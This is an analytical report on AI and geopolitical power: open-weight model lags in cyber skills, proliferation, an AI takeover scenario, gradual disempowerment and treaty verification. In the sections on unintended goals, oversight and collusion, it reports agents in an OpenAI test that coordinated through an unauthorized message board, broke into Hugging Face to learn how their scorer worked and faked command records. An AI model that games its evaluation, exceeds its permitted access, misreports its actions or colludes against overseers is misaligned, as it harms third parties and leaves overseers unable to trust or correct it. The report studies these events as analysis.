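The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a more careful measurement in July 2026, but only of cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with American models whose weights are private. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

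AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without help, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than an American model that was seven months older and wasn't the best available when it was released. AISI treats these longer tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It estimates an overall gap of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

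AISI warns against generalizing these results to other capabilities. It also compared open models with closed ones, so the gap between the United States and China could be different. A Chinese company might be keeping a better model private, and American companies might be using models they haven't released.

A gap measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched models from February, before those jumps. AISI says its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them. If the next Chinese models take a year to do so, the gap will have been widening when it appeared to be narrowing.

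A model's cost may matter more for Authoritarian Advantage than whether it is a few months behind the best. On short tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices, while the American model it resembled cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. A poor country choosing a model for its schools or tax office would have good reason to accept a lag of a few months for the lower price.

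### Electricity, robots and adoption

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes hardware as the clearest American advantage and energy as an expanding Chinese one. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but it is short of the chips needed to use that electricity for AI. Its energy advantage will matter much more if that shortage ends, or if American companies buy chips faster than utilities can connect new data centers. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, the four largest American cloud companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, so the second possibility is realistic.

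China's lead is clearest in industrial robots, since it installs more of them than all other countries combined. Most of these robots repeat fixed movements, so China leads in conventional automation more than in AI. But the same suppliers and technicians could later install smarter robots.

It is harder to say who is ahead in adopting AI. China might reach much of the State Council's 70 percent target just because people replaced their phones, since its category of smart devices includes AI-powered phones, cars, household appliances and wearables. The target sounds far beyond what most countries have achieved, but reaching it that way would add little to China's national power compared with factories producing more with the same workers. Rebecca Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, sees "a lot of hype" in the official program and warns that embracing AI so fully doesn't guarantee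 success. The dictator's dilemma also applies here, because officials whose superiors judge them by a penetration rate will be tempted to inflate it.

### Russia and other adversaries

The definition covers any adversary, but very little of the analysis applies to Russia, Iran or North Korea, because none of them has China's combination of AI developers, factories and electricity. Pavel and colleagues mention Russia only in passing. Anthropic focuses on the Chinese Communist Party because it considers that regime the most able to use advanced AI to entrench authoritarian rule.

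The arguments about repression and advice apply more widely. Russia, for example, already uses facial recognition against protesters, and its leaders badly misjudged how Ukraine would respond to the 2022 invasion. An AI trained on optimistic reports from the security services might well have made the same mistake.

Weaker adversaries could gain most by using Chinese models. Russia or North Korea can download an open-weight Chinese model the day it is released, which by AISI's estimate would put them only 4 to 7 months behind the best American models in cyber skills. They would still need chips to run it, but far fewer for a hacking campaign than for training a new model.

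Downloadable Chinese models would probably make countries such as Russia and North Korea more dangerous without making them great powers. North Korean hackers could steal more money, and Russia could sabotage more power stations in Europe, but neither country could match American output or offer the world an alternative to American technology. They would also depend on China to keep releasing its best models. If China stopped, they could keep using the models they had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind with each new American or Chinese release.

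## The United States and its adversaries both lose power

The open-weight models that could help Russia or North Korea are just as available to companies, criminal gangs and individuals. If AGI spread the same way, it might weaken both the US and Chinese governments. In this end state, the United States and its adversaries all have less power than before AGI, and someone or something else usually gains the power they lose.

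Pavel and colleagues describe two scenarios in which the United States and its adversaries both lose power. In the Wild Frontier, power goes to the many firms, groups and individuals who obtain AGI. In the AGI Coup, it goes to AI systems that escape human control. Humans could also lose influence to AI more slowly, without a revolt, as governments and companies stop needing them. A war that ruined both sides would fit this end state too, but Pavel and colleagues treat war as something that could stop AGI development.

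### AGI in everyone's hands

In the Wild Frontier, export controls fail or new producers learn to make advanced chips. Powerful models spread because developers release them, thieves steal their weights, or training turns out to be cheaper than expected. Careful developers try to control superintelligence, but reckless ones build it anyway, and some of their systems malfunction and damage critical infrastructure. The United States loses power because it has to deal with automated hacking, mass layoffs, hostile states and armed radicals all at once, rather than because any single opponent defeats it. Its rivals have the same problem.

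The scenario has three main premises: AGI is cheap, models leak or developers release them, and states can't defend themselves. The first two are partial substitutes, because anyone who downloads or steals a trained model pays only to run it. The scenario therefore requires weak defenses and either cheap training or a leaked or released model.

This outcome also requires damage to both sides. If cheap AGI caused chaos in the United States while China contained it by policing its internet and data centers, an adversary would gain power. Pavel and colleagues don't explain why the two countries would suffer equally.

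### How quickly open models catch up

The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured this with an index that combines many tests of ability. The gap averaged 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The real lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily. It suggests that the lag is almost twice as long as public tests show, which would make it nearly eight months instead of four. The post adds that private tests might exaggerate the lag, because testers often run Chinese models through outside companies that may degrade their performance.

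In October 2026, the best open model matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The lag seems to be longer in cyber skills, which matter most for the Wild Frontier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the previous best open model, GLM-5.2, to be significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

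These results support the premise that capable models spread, but with a delay that a government could use. If a closed model can break into hospital networks, hospitals have perhaps half a year to fix their software before anyone can download a similar model. Britain's AI Security Institute warns that this delay is shrinking, which leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

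The lag doesn't show that developers would release AGI. If Beijing decided that a downloadable AGI threatened its rule, it could order Chinese companies, which make most of the leading open models, to stop publishing weights. The spread of AGI would then depend on theft or on how many others could afford to train it.

### The cost of training

Epoch AI estimates how many arithmetic operations developers used to train some of these models. The table gives the estimates in trillions of trillions of operations, with each model's score on the index.

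| Model | Released | Weights | Training operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 21 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 66 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months later with about one-eleventh of the computing. It also scored 22 points more than GPT-4 with about a quarter of the computing. (Epoch AI calls its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.)

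If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training Kimi K2.5 would take about 4 million chip-hours and cost roughly $8 million, while training Grok 4 would cost about $700 million. A small country or a rich criminal organization could afford $8 million, but it would have more trouble finding the engineers. The $8 million also excludes the engineers' salaries, the data and failed experiments.

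The table suggests that leading is expensive and following is much cheaper. Followers probably save money partly by using the leaders' published research and distilling their models. The first AGI could therefore cost many billions of dollars, as in Cold War 2, and still lead to the Wild Frontier a year or two later.

Running a model also requires chips, but perhaps not many. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. If that pattern held, home computers would be able to run something close to AGI within about a year of its invention. A government with a million times as much computing power could still run far more copies. Private AGI would threaten that government mainly in fields where one copy can do great harm before the government's many copies can repair the damage.

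### Whether states can defend themselves

Computer security might be such a field. Software developers often publish a repair in their code before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study the repair to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model, had used this method to build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. A victim only had to click once. Developers can respond by delivering updates faster, but a hospital that tests every update before installing it can't easily install them faster.

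Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's systems attacked it in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right, since a technology company can probably use AI to defend itself within days, but a rural hospital or a small town's waterworks probably can't.

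Biology worries many people more, because a single successful attack could kill millions. Pavel and colleagues quote OpenAI's April 2025 warning that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In early 2026, the research group Active Site published a randomized trial in which it gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. About 5 percent of the people with AI completed the core series, compared with about 7 percent of those without it.

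The difference could easily have been due to chance. The group with AI did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit, and it used models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the best. Still, it suggests that novices lacked practical skill and time to fix mistakes more than they lacked written advice. A downloaded model can't make up for that until it can guide a beginner much better or control a robot.

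Even a successful attack wouldn't necessarily transfer power to the attackers. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government gained new surveillance powers and created the Department of Homeland Security. Governments that faced constant attacks by small groups might similarly extend their control over citizens and companies. They would still lose power abroad if the effort used up their money and attention, which seems to be what Pavel and colleagues mean by the strain on state resources.

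### The nuclear forecasts of the 1960s

Pavel and colleagues compare the Wild Frontier to American fears of nuclear proliferation in the 1960s, especially after China's first nuclear test in 1964. In 1963, President Kennedy said there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, but there are nine today.

The forecasts were wrong partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes a large plant that spies and inspectors can often find. Governments also took the forecasts seriously and tried to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The United States protected allies such as West Germany and Japan, which gave them less reason to build their own bombs. It also worked with the Soviet Union on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, because neither wanted more nuclear rivals.

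Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium in that only a few factories can make them. The United States and China would also share an interest in keeping AGI from terrorists, even while competing with each other. But each new bomb requires more uranium, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can easily copy them, so a single theft could undo years of successful controls. Chips also have millions of legitimate users, so governments can't guard them as they guard bomb material. The nuclear case is a good reason to doubt that proliferation is inevitable, but limiting the spread of AGI would probably require governments to act before the first serious leak.

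### The AGI Coup

In the AGI Coup scenario, a few companies race to build superhuman systems, and armies and businesses rush to use them. People come to depend on the systems more than the systems depend on people. The systems coordinate to pursue their own goals, and by the time people notice, they can't turn the systems off without shutting down much of society. A coalition of AI systems becomes the dominant geopolitical actor.

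Pavel and colleagues base this on four assumptions:

1. Capable AI systems acquire goals that their developers didn't intend.
2. Human oversight and technical safeguards fail to stop them.
3. The systems collude effectively.
4. Together, they can overthrow existing governments.

When Pavel and colleagues wrote, the evidence came mostly from theory and small experiments. An incident in July 2026 provided much better evidence about the first three. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to test how well they could exploit known software flaws. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated. Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible, and the agents assigned those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

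METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents found a way to leave messages for each other through a shared software system. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Roughly 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face to try to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

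### Unintended goals

OpenAI wanted the agents to exploit particular flaws, but they tried to get a passing score by any available means. This kind of failure is easy to explain because training rewards systems for high scores. METR found that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined it anyway, because they expected the cheating research to be useful and were inclined to help other agents.

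This is strong evidence that AI systems can pursue goals their developers didn't intend, but weaker evidence that they seek power for its own sake. The agents gained access to other computers because it might help them pass a test, and in the cases METR examined, they tampered with records to fool the scorer, not the staff. Pavel and colleagues also cite theoretical results that many kinds of autonomous agents would seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. The July agents' behavior fits that argument, but it lasted only a few days and served a narrow goal.

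The setting probably contributed as well, because the agents were already taking a hacking test. Hacking a different target was a smaller step for them than it would be for a system that answers customers' emails. METR did not investigate how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Failed oversight

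Pavel and colleagues expect oversight to fail partly because people defer to automated judgments, especially when they are in a hurry or can't easily check the answer. They also worry about plans to use AI systems to supervise stronger ones, since an error at one stage could carry over to the next.

The July incident supports these concerns. OpenAI has said its agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted about three days. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of free computing to study roughly 1,300 agents' records, but they still had to delegate much of the reading to AI systems they describe as often unreliable. In about 7 percent of the records, an agent had made it look as if it ran one command when it actually ran another.

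On the other hand, the agents wrote down their plans in plain language and OpenAI kept the records, so METR could establish what they were trying to do. The false entries it found were small tests, although it can't rule out that it missed better ones. The agents also overestimated how closely OpenAI was watching. Early on, they worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but didn't submit those answers because they thought the scorer would check their methods. METR understands that no such check existed.

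Investigators' ability to read AI systems' reasoning may be temporary. If future systems learn to conceal their plans, or do more of their thinking in a form people can't read, investigators will have much less evidence.

The terms of the inquiry also limit what outsiders can conclude. OpenAI set the dates and could remove nonpublic information from the report, though METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where the report notes otherwise. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive and said that AI companies should give investigators the kind of access that the government's plane crash investigators have.

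### Collusion

In 2025, Pavel and colleagues acknowledged that their scenario assumed larger-scale collusion than existing research had shown. A year later, the July agents went far beyond that research. One became a coordinator and, in its active periods, sent about a tenth of all work assignments on the message board. Other agents delegated the work they were assigned. The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment and vetoing each other's actions, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. METR found that they reached milestones that agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

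Their cooperation also broke down at times. Agents duplicated each other's work, clashed, and sometimes crashed their own systems. At least one refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in, but the 1,200 agents that ever used it were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. METR doesn't establish how many of the others found the board and ignored it.

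Collusion was also unusually easy for these agents because they were all OpenAI models and many had the same problem. In the AGI Coup, systems from competing companies would have to trust each other and agree on what to do with the world afterward. The incident is slight evidence against such unity, since Hugging Face's defenders used a Chinese model against OpenAI's agents.

### Overthrowing governments

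The July incident does not come close to showing that AI systems could overthrow a government. The agents broke into a technology company but never found a general way to cheat the test during the period METR studied. They depended on OpenAI's computers, and activity on the board fell sharply after many of their runs ended. They had no role in running an army or a power grid.

Pavel and colleagues loosely compare a coup by AGI systems to a military coup, but don't describe how it would happen. They say its likelihood is difficult to assess because it depends on the systems' abilities and the safeguards around them. In their scenario, armies already rely on AGI for critical tasks, so a coup by those systems would need much less force than an invasion from outside.

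The coup succeeds only if all four assumptions hold. They aren't independent, because a system that could deceive the people watching it would probably also be better at hiding its cooperation with other systems and at defeating a government. The chance that all four hold could therefore be much higher than 1 in 16, which is what it would be if each had an even chance and they were independent. The first three assumptions being true in a software test is weak evidence that they would hold for more capable systems under stricter controls.

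*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". It does seem to be a major warning shot, but the claim that it might be the last is a personal forecast that depends on whether later systems become better at hiding.

### Why "centralized" is a loose label

Pavel and colleagues classify the AGI Coup as a scenario in which one actor leads, although several companies compete in it. This classification fits the end of the scenario, when a single coalition of AI systems dominates, better than the beginning.

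Having more developers could raise or lower the risk. A true monopoly might have more time to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner argues about a large national lead. But its systems would all be copies or close relatives of one another, and the July agents show how readily such systems can cooperate. With many developers, the most reckless one could release a system that the others would never have built. The Wild Frontier includes such a developer, so it could turn into the AGI Coup, with power passing first to thousands of people and then to the machines they had failed to control.

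### Losing influence without a revolt

Pavel and colleagues mention that people might voluntarily hand over authority to AI because it is more efficient. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea in detail and argues that humans could permanently lose control of their societies even if AI improved slowly and no AI system ever tried to seize power.

The argument starts with two reasons institutions serve people. The first is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions need people to do the work. In the United States, workers have received around 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of GDP. A government that wants revenue and a capable army has to keep its population reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.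 This need for people is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

AI could weaken the government's need for citizens in three ways:

- **Taxes:** if machines do most of the work, most revenue comes from the companies that own or run them, and the government has less reason to invest in its people.
- **Security:** besides obeying every order, as Aschenbrenner warned, automated police and soldiers have no friends or relatives among the people they police.
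- **Law:** if AI systems draft and interpret laws, the rules might become too complicated for citizens to use or even understand.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a rentier state, which relies on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and they are often less responsive to everyone else.

Taxing AI companies to pay every citizen an income would prevent poverty, but it would leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer needed them. If a future government cut the payments, people couldn't go on strike, because nobody would need their work. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state without solving it.

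People can lose power in relative or absolute terms. In relative disempowerment, they may live well, with excellent public services and little crime, but have less and less say over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain basic goods because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, or because the state treats them as a nuisance.

Competition could lead both the United States and China to lose power to AI. If AI makes military and economic decisions faster than people do, a country that insists on human approval will fall behind one that doesn't. Each government would have good reason to remove people from one more decision, even if both would be better off keeping people involved.

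The example of rentier states only partly supports the argument. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil income, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before it found the oil. Existing democracies might likewise survive automation if their citizens protected their rights while they still had influence. But Norway also taxes its people heavily and needs them as teachers, soldiers and officials. A fully automated state would not need its people's taxes or labor, so Norway's example can't show whether democracy would survive in one.

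*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The early stages could interfere with the later ones, since mass unemployment might reduce the spending that pays for AI development or bring to power a government that restricts it. Kulveit and colleagues reply in part that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture in favor of further automation. Other industries, such as tobacco, have used their wealth this way, but governments eventually restricted smoking.

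Even if their argument is right, it doesn't quite describe the end state in which states lose power. For a long time, the government would grow stronger while its citizens lost power. It would have more revenue, a more obedient army and fewer citizens able to resist it, and it might have more influence abroad than ever. Later, officials might rely so heavily on AI advice that they no longer made real decisions, but the country could remain formidable to its rivals. Like a domestic coup, gradual disempowerment could therefore count as an American gain under Pavel and colleagues' definition.

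### States that depend on AI companies

AI companies, rather than AI systems, might end up with the decisive power. For example, a government could keep its courts and its seat at the United Nations while its tax office, army and hospitals all run on AI from two companies. The experts Pavel and colleagues interviewed doubted that governments could keep pace with the private companies developing AI.

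A government can depend on a company without losing power to it. The US military has long relied on a few private companies for its fighter jets, and those companies aren't generally thought to run American foreign policy. The government is their main customer, owns the jets once it has bought them, and can prosecute executives who break the law. An AI company might be in a stronger position, because it can change or withdraw its service at any moment and has millions of other customers.

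A better test is what would happen in a serious disagreement between the government and its AI supplier. A government that could switch to another supplier within weeks, or legally compel the company to keep working, would still have most of its power. If it had to give way because its army would stop functioning, it would have lost power regardless of its constitutional powers. Having several suppliers helps only if the government can move its work between them.

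The answer also depends on where the company is. Its data centers, staff and bank accounts are mostly in its home country, whose government can seize or tax them. A smaller country that buys AI from an American company has no such control over the company. It would depend on the company and therefore on the U.S. government, so some of the power it lost would count as an American gain.

The British East India Company is an extreme historical case. By about 1800, it governed much of India and had a private army larger than Britain's own. It also lobbied Parliament, where some of its shareholders sat. Yet the company needed a charter from Parliament and the protection of the Royal Navy. Britain gradually brought it under control and took over its territory in 1858. For most of that time, the company's conquests made Britain stronger abroad, even though ministers in London didn't fully direct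 them.

An AI company could escape this kind of control more easily if its systems also ran the police and courts meant to enforce the law against it. The present signs for the United States are mixed. American chip controls show that Washington can cut its companies off from valuable customers. But OpenAI, not a public authority, decided which outsiders could examine the July incident and which dates they could study. The Next Web reports that the White House's new framework for reviewing advanced models' cyber risks is voluntary and reportedly doesn't cover open models.

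If American companies escaped their government's control, this end state would follow only if Beijing lost control of its companies as well. Otherwise, China would gain on the United States. Beijing seems less likely than Washington to lose control, at least while humans run both the Chinese government and its companies. In 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, one of the country's most valuable technology companies, two days before it was due, after its founder had publicly criticized them.

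## Development is halted

In this end state, work on AGI stops before anyone has built it. Two scenarios from Pavel and colleagues suggest that AGI could still affect geopolitics, although the researchers conclude that it "has no impact on geopolitics". In the Corked Bottle, the United States and China secretly keep working on AGI despite a treaty, and in Mushroom Cloud Computing, China's fear of falling behind could lead to war.

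The definition makes more sense if it refers only to AGI itself, which can't shift power if it doesn't exist. Fear of AGI, or hope of building it first, could still start a war. Elsewhere, Pavel and colleagues describe the end state more loosely, with development "halted or significantly delayed". This wording covers the Corked Bottle, where the treaty slows AGI without stopping it.

The balance of power would keep shifting even after a complete halt, because companies and armies would keep finding uses for the AI they already had. If models stopped improving, the American lead in models would matter less, and China's advantages in electricity and factory robots would matter more. An adversary could therefore gain power during a halt.

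### Halts, pauses, slowdowns and limits

People who talk about stopping AI may have any of four arrangements in mind.

| Arrangement | What developers do | When AGI could arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Stop working toward AGI, with no date for resuming | Only if governments lift the ban or someone breaks it |
| Pause | Stop for a set time or until they meet a condition, then resume | Later than otherwise |
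| Slowdown | Keep working, but with less computing power or more safety checks | Later than otherwise, without any further decision |
| Capability limit | Build systems up to a certain level and no further | Only if the limit is too high, or someone breaks it |

The Corked Bottle is officially a capability limit but in practice a slowdown. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, would use a capability limit to halt development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable, potentially for decades. The treaty is mainly meant to prevent ASI, but it would stop development before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.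 The paper suggests lifting the restrictions only after years of success in alignment research, among other conditions.

What happens to the chips matters more the longer an arrangement is meant to last. During a short pause, companies keep their data centers and staff so they can resume quickly. In a halt, keeping them ready is dangerous, because a country that abandoned the treaty might build ASI before anyone could stop it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for ASI. They chose instead to leave the chips in place, under guard, so that people could keep using today's AI.

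### A warning and a short list of developers

The Corked Bottle begins with an AI accident, such as a malfunction that damages critical infrastructure. The accident has to happen before AGI exists and be serious enough to frighten both Washington and Beijing. But a government might learn the wrong lesson from it. If a Chinese system failed, for example, American leaders might conclude that the United States should hurry to build a safer one.

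Past scares have quickly produced modest agreements. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but both went on building warheads. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents, but most countries with nuclear power kept using it. Judging by these cases, an AI accident seems more likely to lead to limited measures, such as a hotline, than to a halt in development.

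Scher and colleagues think governments would act even without an accident if they understood the danger. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything. But people can accept that estimate and still want their own country to build such AI first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, as of mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

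The treaty also depends on AGI remaining difficult to build, because every country or company that can build it has to agree. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. They expect that the two countries could get nearly everyone else to join by offering security guarantees and access to AI, and by sanctioning those who refuse.

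### How inspectors would watch the chips

Nobody knows how to predict exactly what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft treaty limits the amount of computing used in training. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Training GPT-4 took about 21 times as much computing as the treaty would allow, and training Kimi K2.5, the cheaply trained Chinese model, took almost 6 times the limit.

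Enforcing the limit would take four steps:

1. Governments find the existing chips, using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, spies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.
2. Owners move them into monitored facilities. Nobody may keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips anywhere else.
3. Inspectors track new chips from the few factories that can make them.
4. Inspectors check what the chips are doing, at first by visiting them and later, if the technology works, through tamper-resistant devices built into the chips.

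Under the 16-chip rule, a hidden cluster of the permitted size would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, at the rate of 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip used earlier to estimate training costs. It would reach 10²² in 18 days. It could therefore train small models but, for now, nothing near the limit.

International nuclear inspectors already do similar work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares chip registries to countries' records of their nuclear material, and monitoring electricity use to testing the environment for traces of that material. But border guards can detect nuclear material by its radiation, whereas a smuggled chip looks like any other electronics. Large data centers are easier to find because they need a lot of power and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, draws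 on catalogs of the largest sites and research into cooling systems.

Checking what known chips are doing is a separate problem, made harder because neither government would trust equipment made by the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all data that enters or leaves a cluster. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a larger body of data. If a company later claimed that it had used its chips throughout March to answer customers' questions, inspectors could compare its records with the fingerprints. The method provides no evidence about undeclared chips.

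Undeclared chips may be the hardest part of verification. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests a system to account for how each country used its computing power, so that the unexplained part, or "dark compute", falls to an acceptable level. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania.

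The acceptable share of unaccounted-for chips would have to be very low. If a country had a million chips and inspectors could account for 99 percent of them, the remaining 10,000 could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, more than 100 times the treaty's limit and about six times what training GPT-4 required. Hiding 10,000 chips in one building would be difficult because of the electricity they use, and spreading them over hundreds of sites would make training slower and harder. Inspectors would therefore need both accurate records of chips and a good chance of finding large secret sites.

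Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors to the collection, doubt that this approach can work. Civilian and military AI often run on the same chips and do the same things, so inspectors who looked closely enough to catch cheating would also learn military and commercial secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by using distinct hardware. That could help with arms control, but it wouldn't stop AGI, because a company could build it for entirely civilian purposes.

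### When training gets cheaper

A fixed limit on computing power becomes weaker as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. Using 2023 methods, a secret project would need about 1,700 chips to train a model like GPT-4 in a year. After three years of progress at that rate, it would need about 60, which it could divide into four clusters of the permitted size. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, by itself cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

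For this reason, the draft treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues believe such a ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and watch for suspicious job changes. Developers could still work on specialized systems, such as self-driving cars.

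Counting researchers will be less useful if AI systems do more of the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests using software to scan everything people ask AI systems to do, and everything the systems produce, for signs of forbidden work. It acknowledges that researchers with a small secret data center could still find better methods. But they couldn't use those methods on monitored chips without risking being caught, and nearly all of the largest data centers would be monitored.

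A government that tracks scientists and reads requests to AI systems could easily use the same tools against dissidents. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan carries some risk of authoritarian rule but argue that the alternative is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. Their comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty. If it is decades away, governments would begin the surveillance immediately to prevent a distant danger.

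They also argue against waiting until the danger is clearer. Once trained, a model can run on far fewer chips than its training required, so governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. Delay would also give more countries time to build secret data centers.

### Why a country might keep the agreement

Whether a government complies depends partly on what it thinks the other will do. In the following game, each country either holds back or races. The American payoff comes first in each pair, and d is the harm to both countries from the disaster that might follow if either one races.

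| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 3, 3 | −d, 4 − d |
| The United States races | 4 − d, −d | 1 − d, 1 − d |

If neither country fears a disaster, d is zero and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A country that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

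If d is greater than 1, a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, because 4 − d is less than 3. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, however large d becomes. If China is racing, the United States will suffer the disaster whatever it does, so it does better by racing and getting the extra 1.

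Fear of disaster makes an agreement possible but not certain. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is better when p is greater than 1/d, where d is the harm from a disaster. When d is 2, the country must think its rival is more than 50 percent likely to hold back. When d is 10, the threshold falls to 10 percent. Scientific evidence about the danger and better inspections can therefore partly substitute for each other, since the evidence raises d and the inspections raise p.

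This result depends on one reckless country being as dangerous as two. If the harm from the disaster is instead d when one country races and 2d when both do, a country facing a racing rival gets −d by holding back and 1 − 2d by racing. It therefore prefers to hold back if d is greater than 1, and mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium. A second racer probably does add some risk, by giving the first less time for safety work and creating another system that could escape. Governments that believed this would find it easier to stop.

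Inspections can also work when governments don't fear disaster, provided they catch cheating early. If d is zero again, and the other country starts racing too when inspectors catch a cheat in time, both end up with 1. If inspectors catch a fraction q of violations, cheating is worth 4 − 3q on average, which is less than the 3 from complying if q is more than a third. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, inspectors would have to catch more than about 78 percent. An agreement therefore needs much better inspectors if governments expect AGI to bring a decisive advantage.

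### Two RAND models of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, make the reward for racing more explicit. The first country to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. A careful country has a probability x of beating a hasty one, where x is less than a half, and if both choose the same speed, each has an even chance. If either country hurries, both pay a cost c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when:

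(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

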